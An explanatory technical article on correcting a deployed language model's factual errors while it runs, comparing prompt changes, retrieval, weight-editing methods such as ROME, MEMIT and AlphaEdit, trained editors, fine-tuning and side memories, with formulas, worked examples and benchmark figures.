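# Editing a Deployed Language Model to Correct Its Errors While It Runs

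## What it means to edit a model in service

Model editing means changing how a trained language model answers particular questions while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Developers normally freeze a model when they release it, so errors from its training data and facts that have since become outdated remain until a newer model replaces it. Editing in service, or online editing, means correcting the model while people are using it.

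In early summer 2025, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) asked several AI assistants questions about the news. ChatGPT's answers named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor of Germany, although Friedrich Merz had taken office a month earlier (DW, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). This test was part of a larger study, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from four assistants. They found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, and outdated information was among the most common faults. If the operator of such an assistant hears about the Scholz error and wants it gone within minutes, the options depend on how the assistant produces an answer.

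### Where the answer comes from

A language model computes each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, using billions of numbers, its weights, which training has set. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, and every layer changes it. A layer has two main parts. Attention lets information flow between tokens: the layer computes a key and a value for each token, and the match between a later token's query and an earlier token's key sets how much of the earlier value flows forward. The feed-forward part, often labelled MLP for multilayer perceptron, then works on each token's vector separately. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write it as

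$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others as they are.

Much editing research treats this formula as a kind of memory. The vector that enters $W_2$ is a key, the vector that comes out is a value, and the matrix stores the mapping between them. In this view, the words "Chancellor of Germany" produce a certain key in some layer, and the resulting value pushes the output towards "Scholz". Correcting the fact means altering $W_2$ so that the same key produces a value that leads to "Merz", which is roughly what the weight-editing methods ROME and MEMIT do. This view is an approximation, and Zhang and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that such neurons store facts in any ordinary sense. In their own experiments, techniques for locating a fact tended to pick out the region for the entity (Germany, say) and miss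 the rest of the fact.

An operator can also leave the weight matrix unchanged and add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which is a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ beside the frozen matrix $W_0$. The layer then computes $h = W_0x + BAx$, in the notation of *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026). If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 at a rank of 8. $B$ starts as all zeros, so a new adapter changes nothing until it is trained. Unloading a trained adapter restores the original layer.

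When a request arrives, the server first runs the whole prompt through the model, a step called prefill, and stores the attention keys and values of every token in a KV cache. These keys and values are separate from the feed-forward store. The server then produces the answer token by token without processing the prompt again. Servers also share the cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions. Sharing stops at the first token that differs, because the cached keys and values of later tokens depend on it.

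That detail affects how much computation a correction requires. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) measured the effect on a live server by changing one field in a shop policy of about 8,066 tokens. Rewriting the field in place, early in the text, gave a cache hit rate of 1.0%. Keeping the old text and appending the new value as an erratum gave a hit rate of 98.5% and 1.6 to 14.5 times the throughput, with larger gains under heavier load. The cache also depends on the model's weights, so editing them can leave stale caches behind.

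Retrieval needs no change to the model. A search system looks for documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the prompt before prefill.

### The edit request and four measures

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) defines an edit request as a pair $e = (x, y^{\text{new}})$, a question and the answer the model should now give. An editing algorithm takes the weights $\theta$ and the request and returns new weights, $\theta' = \mathcal{E}(\theta, e)$. In a running service, the request must also specify which inputs the change should apply to. If the edit updates who is Chancellor, it should apply to every question that depends on who holds the office now. It should not apply to "Who was Chancellor in 2023?", even though the wording is almost the same.

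Four measures then tell the operator whether the edit worked.

| Measure | What it tests | Example question | Right result after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The question in the request | Who is the Chancellor of Germany? | Friedrich Merz |
| Generalization | The same question in other words | Who heads the German government? | Friedrich Merz |
| Locality | Questions outside the request | Who was Chancellor in 2023? Who is President of France? | The same answers as before |
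| Portability | Consequences of the new fact | Which party does the Chancellor belong to? | The CDU (Scholz's party is the SPD) |

A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Jung and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using a benchmark of roughly 3,000 cases. They applied the edits one after another and let the model write its own answers. AlphaEdit scored 0.60 on reliability, 0.51 on generalization, 0.21 on locality, and 0.08 on questions that use the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. Some of that is damage from making so many edits to one model, and a single correction should do better. Still, an operator who checked only the question in the complaint would have missed most of these problems. Jung and colleagues also track general capabilities, meaning whether the model still reasons, writes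 and follows instructions as well as it did before the edits.

### Five ways to respond

Besides editing, the operator can change the prompt, retrieve a document, fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) or retrain it from scratch. The two main forms of edit are a weight edit, which changes the existing parameters, and a side memory, which stores corrections beside frozen weights and applies one when an input matches it, as in GRACE. The times below are orders of magnitude and exclude the time for testing.

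| Response | Time to make | Extra cost per answer | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Minutes | A few more tokens in every conversation | Until the operator removes the line |
| Retrieve a document | Minutes, where a search system exists | A search, and the retrieved text | While the document is current and the search finds it |
| Edit | Seconds to minutes | None for a weight edit, a lookup for a side memory | Until the next model, or until later edits spoil it |
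| Fine-tune | Hours to days, done with care | None, or very little with an adapter | Until the next model |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | None | Until the fact changes again |

Operators already use the prompt this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, places a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its own apps, partly to supply up-to-date information, according to its *System prompts*. One version, dated 9 November 2026 and included in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), is for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in May of that year. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, and it states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". For officeholders, the prompt has only a general instruction to give the latest information from training, mention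 that it may be out of date, and point to web search. One line could correct the model's answer about the Chancellor, but no operator can list every change of minister or mayor since May. Anthropic's prompt updates also don't reach outside developers who call the model through its programming interface.

A prompt fix may be needed only briefly. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the prompt for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. Without that line, the model would deny it. Anthropic dropped the line ten weeks later with Opus 4.7, which was released on 16 April and had reliable knowledge up to January 2026. Frequent releases make correction easier, since each fix has to hold only until the next model. They don't remove the need for it, since even Opus 4.7 was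 about three months behind the news when it came out.

A model that uses retrieval can receive the right text and still give a wrong answer. EBU and BBC report that when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and then gave the date of his death. In other cases, the assistant's sources were out of date.

Fine-tuning on one error takes very little time. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, corrected 1,392 sentences one at a time in GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights. Plain fine-tuning took 0.26 seconds per correction, against 0.64 for ROME and 0.13 for GRACE, but it wrecked the model. Perplexity on ordinary web pages, which measures how badly the model predicts their text, rose from 15.98 to 1,449, while with GRACE it ended at 15.84. Periodically retraining on all earlier corrections took 23.4 seconds per correction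 and left perplexity even higher, at 2,394. Careful fine-tuning takes hours or days because someone has to assemble data that protects the rest of the model and then check the result.

Retraining a model just to correct one fact, such as who is Chancellor, makes no sense. According to Hartvigsen and colleagues, training LLaMA, an early Meta model, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost more than $2.4 million.

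The argument for editing is that it is precise. Zhang and colleagues compared it with five related techniques, including fine-tuning and retrieval, and credited only editing with precise control over what changes. AlphaEdit's locality score suggests that such control is better treated as an aim, which particular methods achieve to different degrees.

### From one patch to a stream of errors

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem in its modern form. At the time, practitioners could retrain the network with the mistake added to the data, or keep a lookup table that overrode the network on known bad inputs but failed when someone reworded the question. Sinitsin and colleagues wanted an editor that was reliable, local and efficient in time and memory, and they trained networks so that a few steps of gradient descent would fix a mistake. On a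 small image classifier, this roughly halved the average shift in test error after an edit, from 1.77% to 0.86%, but made training about 2.5 times slower. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) pointed out that such training alters the model itself, with no guarantee that the editable version will answer as the original did. Sinitsin and colleagues also described their setup as "not sequential in nature". Hartvigsen and colleagues started instead from a deployed model that receives a stream of inputs and gets some of them wrong. After each correction, the model has to answer the corrected input properly, keep the earlier corrections and behave as before on its training data. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) expresses this process as a recursion, in which the editor takes the model $f_{t-1}$ and the $t$-th mistake and returns $f_t$.

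### What "online" adds

Researchers often use "online" to mean only that corrections arrive one at a time. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026), for example, treats "online" and "sequential" as synonyms. An operator also has to keep the service answering while applying corrections, preserve old corrections when adding new ones, and may need to remove any of them later.

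A stream of corrections is hard to handle because the operator can't wait for a full batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared sequential and batch editing on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits in sequence, whereas edits made together in one batch still worked at 10,000. Saving up corrections would therefore damage the model less, but the model would keep naming Scholz as chancellor for longer. The operator also has little data to work with. Hartvigsen and colleagues assume only the input that failed and the right answer, with no access to the training data and no ready set of paraphrases.

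People keep using the service during an edit, so a conversation may begin before a correction and end after it, and two users may get different answers to the same question. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, describes how such a difference looked to users. On the morning of 30 September 2026, the US government's chatbot, America.gov, refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. Later that day Lotz got an answer too. Nobody outside the service knows the cause. It may have been chance, a difference between the two models behind the chatbot, a change in its instructions, or old stored replies, which America.gov says it may keep for up to two hours. If a server keeps sending stored answers for that long, some users will see an error for two hours even if the operator promised a fix within minutes and edited the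 model that quickly.

Whether an edit lasts has to be tested separately, because a check straight after the edit can't show how later edits will affect it. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) describes how small unintended changes add up and how a later edit can partly overwrite an earlier one. *EvoEdit* (2025) tests for this by scoring the first 100 edits immediately and again after 2,000 edits. The operator therefore has to ask the model about the Chancellor again long after the complaint is closed.

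Finally, a correction can itself be wrong or become outdated, so operators may need to remove it. Anthropic's suspension of its two models lasted 19 days, so an edit in June saying that they were unavailable would have been wrong by July. An edit may also rely on a mistaken news report, or say that a politician has left office who later returns. Removing a line from a prompt is easy. Luo and colleagues make removal nearly as easy by giving each edit its own adapter and a stored key that switches it on, so that deleting the key withdraws the edit. A weight edit is harder to remove because later edits may have changed the same matrix.

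## Writing a correction into the weights

An operator who wants the model to answer "Friedrich Merz" without help from the prompt can change some of its weights. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate the change with linear algebra. MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit train a second network to predict it, and fine-tuning finds it by gradient descent on the new answer. Each method produces a matrix $\Delta$, which the operator adds to one or a few of the model's matrices. In timing tests reported in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), weight edits took longer to make than corrections held outside the weights.

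### Finding the layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which takes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here "Chancellor of Germany", "is" and "Friedrich Merz". To find which layer holds such facts, the researchers used causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times. They save every internal vector from the first, normal run. In the second run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer recalls the fact. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved vector, at one token in one layer. If the right answer becomes likely again, that vector was carrying the fact.

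Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. ROME therefore changes the second MLP matrix of one middle layer.

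The tracing result is a weaker guide to where to edit than it seems. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tracing restored ten neighbouring layers at once and credited the middle one. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested where to edit directly by fine-tuning each of 160 places in Llama 3 8B, five in each layer, on 1,000 new facts. The model could learn the new answers at almost any of these places. The choice of place mainly affected how well the edit carried over to paraphrases and how much general ability the model kept.

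Tracing every fact separately would also be slow. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured six to ten minutes per example on models that handle both images and text. ROME and its successors instead trace a sample of facts once and use the same layers for every edit.

### The key and the new value

Let $W$ be the chosen matrix and each key $k$ a column vector, so that the layer computes $Wk$. To find $k$, ROME runs text ending in "Chancellor of Germany" through the model and reads the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. Earlier words shift this vector a little, so ROME averages it over 50 random prefixes of two to ten tokens.

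The relation plays no part in the key. A question about the Chancellor's name and one about the Chancellor's salary produce nearly the same $k$ if both contain the phrase "Chancellor of Germany", and the new value has to serve for both. ROME looks for that value, $v^*$, by gradient descent while the weights stay frozen. It replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to minimise

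$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right)$$

The first term makes the new answer $o^*$ more likely after the prompt $p$, whichever random opening $x_j$ comes before the prompt. The second term limits how much the edit changes the model's predictions for a prompt $p'$ such as "Chancellor of Germany is a", so that the model still describes the Chancellor as a politician. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

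An edit made this way works in only one direction. The question "What office does Friedrich Merz hold?" has a different subject, and therefore a different key, which the edit did not target.

### The smallest change that fits

ROME now needs a new matrix $W'$ that sends $k$ exactly to $v^*$ and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one hard condition, and its solution is

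$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The column $v^* - Wk$ is the error, the difference between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now. $C$ is the sum (or average, since the scale cancels out) of $kk^\top$ over the keys of ordinary text, which ROME takes from Wikipedia. It has large entries in directions that ordinary keys use heavily. The row $(C^{-1}k)^\top$ measures how much an incoming key resembles $k$, giving less weight to those busy directions. Dividing by $k^\top C^{-1}k$ makes the score of $k$ itself exactly 1. Any other key $q$ gets a share of the same correction:

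$$W'q = Wq + (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}q}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work by hand. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key comes out unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v^* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction more than the second. The error is $(2,0) - (1,1) = (1,-1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25,\,1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$, so the row in the update is $(0.2,\,0.8)$. Multiplying the two and adding the result to $W$ gives

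$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\-0.2 & -0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 0.8\\-0.2 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, as required. The common direction $(1,0)$ moves to $(1.2,-0.2)$, and the rare direction $(0,1)$ moves four times as far, to $(0.8,\,0.2)$. With the identity in place of $C$, both directions would have moved equally far. The total disturbance, which weights each squared move by how much ordinary text uses that direction, is 1.6 with $C$ and 2.5 with the identity.

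So $C$ protects the average sentence. A fact whose key lies along $(0,1)$ gets 80% of the correction meant for the Chancellor, because few Wikipedia passages use that direction and the formula therefore does little to protect it. A fact about the mayor of a small town could easily have such a key. $C$ measures how common a direction is, not which rare facts users care about.

The method worked well for single facts from the start. Meng and colleagues tested it on 10,000 questions in GPT-2 XL, making a separate edit for each, and measured 99.8% accuracy on the edited questions.

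### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact per update. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main difference is that MEMIT gives up the hard condition. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix $K$ and the new values in $V$, and looks for the best compromise between fitting them and leaving ordinary keys alone:

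$$\Delta = RK^\top\left(C_0 + KK^\top\right)^{-1},\qquad R = V - WK,\qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

Each column of $R$ is the error for one fact. $\lambda$ sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones, and 15,000 is a typical value. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to $C$, MEMIT would send $k$ to about $(1.56,\,0.44)$, a little over halfway to $v^*$. A smaller $\lambda$ would bring the result closer to $v^*$ but change the outputs for other keys more.

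MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that layer 8 should output for each fact, then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current output. This edit shifts the keys in later layers, so MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. It continues this way up to layer 8, which supplies whatever difference is left.

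After MEMIT wrote 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0%. Plain fine-tuning scored 69.6%, ahead of both ROME and MEND. The paper suggested that fine-tuning did better because it optimised all the facts together.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to add new facts without disturbing old ones, rather than trading one off against the other. It starts from a matrix $K_0$ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. If a change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights $W$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer's output for all those keys does not change. Such changes lie in what the paper calls the null space of $K_0$.

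To get there, AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are the independent directions that the keys use, along with eigenvalues that measure how much they use each one. It discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. From the remaining eigenvectors, $\hat U$, it builds a projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ that removes the discarded directions from any update. The update for new keys $K_1$ is then

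$$\Delta = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to leave alone, and the identity $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* puts the three methods on one scale. All of them minimise

$$\lambda_1\left\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\right\|^2 + \lambda_2\left\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\right\|^2$$

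where $V_0$ holds the present outputs for the old keys. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts must fit exactly and the solution is ROME's. As $\lambda_2$ does, the old outputs may not move at all, as in AlphaEdit. MEMIT lies between them.

The small example also shows the difficulty with AlphaEdit. The eigenvalues of $C$ in the example are 4 and 1, so the true null space is empty. The same can happen in real models, which is why AlphaEdit uses a threshold. With a threshold of 2, $P$ keeps only the second direction, so the update leaves $(1,0)$ where it was and the whole change falls on $(0,1)$. With the size penalty included, $k$ moves to $(1.5,\,0.5)$. Forcing $k$ all the way to $(2,0)$ would move $(0,1)$ by the full error, further than ROME moved it.

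Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and MEMIT 65.7%. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more likely than the old one, a much easier test than having the model write the answer out. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same result, 99.3%, but in their run the score for related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. Such a drop is possible despite AlphaEdit's guarantee that preserved knowledge is safe, because the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately. They also found that gains were uneven on newer model families, which they traced to assumptions about model architecture, and that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

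The projection may do very little. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that $P$ for Llama 3 8B was almost equal to the identity matrix, since only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold. Switching the projection off hardly changed the results over most of the range they tested, but changing the strength of the size penalty changed them a lot. When they lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions, locality improved, but reliability and generalization dropped sharply because the edit needed some of those directions.

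FisherEdit drops the projection. It uses 1,000 exam-style questions to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and penalises changes to sensitive weights more heavily. Its average score on Llama 3 8B was 88.8, a small gain over AlphaEdit's 87.7. The more important finding, about $P$, is that much of AlphaEdit's advantage seems to come from keeping each update small.

Eskandar and colleagues' method, LOKI, avoids collecting keys. It chooses layers separately for each fact and confines the update to the null space of $W$, which it can compute from the weights alone. They argue that directions missing from the training keys also lie in this null space. But ordinary keys may still use some directions in it, so not every direction is safe to edit. The support for LOKI is therefore mainly experimental, with average accuracy up to 14% higher than earlier methods.

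### Training a network to write the update

ROME and related methods use a formula that specifies what counts as a good edit, while a trained editor learns this from practice edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* introduced one such editor, MEND, in 2021. MEND starts with the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the new answer, which is the direction a training step would move the weights. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns this gradient into a better update.

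A network that maps full gradients to updates would be too large. A gradient has as many entries as its weight matrix, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a single dense layer from one gradient to another would need about 280 trillion weights. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* avoids this because the gradient from one token is always a product $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the vector that entered the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. The editor network needs only these two vectors, and it returns two new ones, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, whose product is the update. *HiEdit* (2026) still uses this decomposition.

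To train the editor, developers need a collection of practice edits, each with a reworded question $x_e$ and an unrelated question $x_{\mathrm{loc}}$. After a practice edit has changed the weights from $W$ to $W'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_{W'}(y_e \mid x_e) + \lambda_{\mathrm{loc}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\,\|\,p_{W'}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\right)$$

The first part rewards generalization and the second rewards locality, so the editor can learn things from the training data that a table of Wikipedia keys does not contain.

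MEND adds up the updates for all the tokens in a batch. This works badly when there are many. If two edits share a key and both call for the same change in its value, the sum makes the change twice, and updates for different keys can cancel each other. MALMEN, from Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, works out what each update would do to its own key and then finds one matrix that does nearly the same for all of them. With the keys in $U$ and the wanted changes in $D$, that matrix is

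$$S^* = DU^\top\left(UU^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

For the shared key, this makes the change only once. MALMEN also separates the editor's computation from the language model's during training, which keeps memory use manageable with thousands of edits. Tan and colleagues used MALMEN to edit hundreds of times more facts at once than MEND could.

Both editors learn from gradients of the original model. Once an edit has changed the weights, the next gradient comes from a slightly different model, and after enough edits the editor is working with inputs unlike any in its training. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the limit for such methods at around 100 edits. Their own method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. At step $t$ it computes the gradient from the weights as they now stand, applies the editor's update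 $\tilde\nabla_{W_t}$, and records a reward

$$r_t = -\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}_t} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{back}_t} + \eta\,\|\tilde\nabla_{W_t}\|^2\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the generalization and locality loss for the current fact. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{back}}$ applies the same loss to the last few facts, with less weight on older ones, and the final term discourages large updates. RLEdit adjusts the editor only at the end of the sequence, to raise the total reward. The paper presents this as reinforcement learning, though in practice the training back-propagates through a sum of losses, much as MEND's does. The new element is training the editor on weights it has already changed.

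After 8,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in rounds of 20, RLEdit scored 89.4% on the edited questions from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, and MALMEN scored 9.9%. When Li and colleagues retrained MALMEN's editor for each new round, its score rose only to 12.2%, so out-of-date training can't fully explain the low score. Later edits were probably overwriting earlier ones, and the $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{back}}$ term penalises this overwriting. RLEdit's performance also varies by model. When Yang and colleagues had models write out their own answers after 3,000 RLEdit edits, Llama 3 8B got 67% right but Mistral 7B got 26%.

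*CaPEdit* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent editor that combines training after single steps with training over whole sequences, mainly to preserve the model's general abilities.

### Fine-tuning on the new fact

In plain fine-tuning, the operator trains the model on the question and the new answer until the model gives that answer. This requires no table of keys or second network. For years researchers used it as a weak baseline, and results like those of Hartvigsen and colleagues, in which fine-tuning wrecked GPT2-XL, seemed to justify that.

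Yang and colleagues argue that the comparisons used fine-tuning wrongly. In editing studies, researchers trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones, whereas ordinary training passes over the whole set of examples several times. Yang's team compared the two orders on 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B, using a common method called FT-M. When trained on one fact at a time, the model answered 75.3% of the edited questions correctly, with 96% on the last fifth of the facts but only 51% on the first fifth. With repeated passes over the same facts, it answered 99.7% correctly.

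The remaining problem was damage to general ability. Averaging the gradient over a small batch of facts, instead of updating after each one, removed much of this damage. Training a better-chosen matrix also helped. In Llama 3 8B, this was the second MLP matrix of layer 22, well above the layers that causal tracing points to. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, kept the average score on general benchmarks at 57.0 after 3,000 edits, compared with 57.3 before. It also scaled to 100,000 edits in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, which then answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly. The method is weaker at generalization, and the same model answered only 57.6% of rephrased questions correctly.

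The method makes repeated passes over a set of facts, which is awkward for an online service, where complaints arrive one by one. Yang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning again on all the corrections each time a new one arrives, or waiting for a small batch to build up. Their average of 0.27 seconds per edit comes from 3,000 edits trained together. At that rate, retraining on all 3,000 to add one more would take about 13 minutes, rather than a quarter of a second. An operator may well accept that delay.

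### What an edit costs

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need their table of ordinary keys before the first edit. The original MEMIT code collects keys from about 44 million tokens for every edited layer. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama 2 7B on one graphics processor. Eskandar and colleagues report roughly 56 hours for Llama 3 8B on an A100, a faster data-centre processor. The operator has to repeat the work for each new base model and finish it before an urgent correction is needed.

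Gupta and colleagues show that most of the 44 million tokens are unnecessary. The formula only requires an invertible matrix, which takes as many independent keys as the length of a key, 16,384 in GPT-J. Using twice that many tokens gave nearly the same results as using 44 million, and processing them took seconds. MEMIT on Llama 2 needed about ten times the key length, or about 0.25% of the original amount. They tested single edits and batches, so we don't yet know whether so few tokens are enough when edits follow one another for months.

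A trained editor needs practice data and a training run for each base model. Training RLEdit took about five minutes for a test of 2,000 edits, or 0.145 seconds per edit. Fine-tuning needs no preparation except choosing which matrix to update. Trying all the candidates takes many training runs, but updating the second MLP matrix in a late layer worked well on each model that Yang and colleagues tried.

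How long the edit itself takes depends on the hardware, the batch size and what the researchers include in the time. The table gives seconds per edit on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The figures come from the two papers on RLEdit and LocFT-BF, *EtCon* (2025), *MetaKE* (2026) and *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026).

| Source and test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | Fine-tuning |
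|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: 8,000 edits, with a share of the preparation | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, 3,000 edits | 9.9 | 12.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *EtCon*: Qwen2.5 7B, one edit at a time | 7.8 | 7.4 | – | 0.6 |
| *MetaKE*: Llama 3, batches of 100 | 3.6 | 3.3 | – | – |
| *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*: Llama 3 8B, 10 edits | 18.3 | 19.9 | – | 6.3 |

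ROME took 21 seconds in the last of these tests and about 2.6 in the first, where MEND took 1.0 and MALMEN 2.3. The times vary between laboratories, but the ranking of the methods stays the same. Locate-then-edit methods take longest because they search for a new $v^*$ by gradient descent for every fact and then solve a large system of equations. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which builds on MEMIT, allows up to 20 gradient steps for each search. RLEdit needs one gradient and one pass through a small network. Any of these times is short enough for an operator handling one urgent complaint.

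Memory is rarely the obstacle for a model of this size. Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. Its keys have 14,336 entries, so $C$ adds about 0.8 GB for each edited layer at 32 bits, and AlphaEdit's $P$ adds as much again. Fine-tuning one MLP matrix with Adam, a standard optimiser, takes about 0.7 GB for the gradient and running averages. A trained editor uses most of its memory during training and needs little afterwards.

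Yang and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they call it practically infeasible to scale methods like ROME and AlphaEdit to much larger models because of the matrices these methods need. MEMIT ran on a model with 20 billion weights in 2022, and Gupta and colleagues removed much of the preparation by using smaller key samples. Still, few published studies test these methods on very large models.

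### Facts, questions and free text

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a correction written as a subject, a relation and an object, because they must locate the subject's last token. User complaints rarely come in that form. To use these methods on free text, *EvoEdit* first runs a program that extracts triples from each sentence, which can lose conditions, dates and reasons. MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit take a question with its answer, which is closer to an edit request, and fine-tuning can use any text.

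Newer locate-then-edit methods can also handle longer passages. According to *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), AnyEdit splits a passage into blocks and edits them in order, beginning from the question. *ManiEdit* (2026) lists several other methods for long text, including a recipe for plain fine-tuning.

A model trained on a passage may still fail to recall some of the facts in it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on passages in a Qwen2.5 model and then asked about single facts. Recall was 59.3% for the first question on a passage and 24.2% for the seventh. Extra training on focused views raised these figures to 85.0% and 36.3%. The same technique lengthened an FT-M edit from 3 seconds to 14, and an edit with μKE, a locate-then-edit method for long text, from 6 seconds to 21.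 An operator may get a better result with a long correction by first splitting it into separate questions and answers.

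## Keeping corrections beside the weights

An operator can store each correction as a separate entry in a side memory instead of changing a matrix that the model also uses for other answers. Each entry has a key that represents the question the model got wrong, a correction, and a scope that sets how close a new question must be to the key for the correction to apply. The server compares every incoming question with the stored keys. If none is close enough, the original, unedited model answers.

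You can undo a correction stored beside the weights by deleting its entry. The correction can harm an unrelated answer only when the system matches it to the wrong question, and the main difficulty is getting this matching right.

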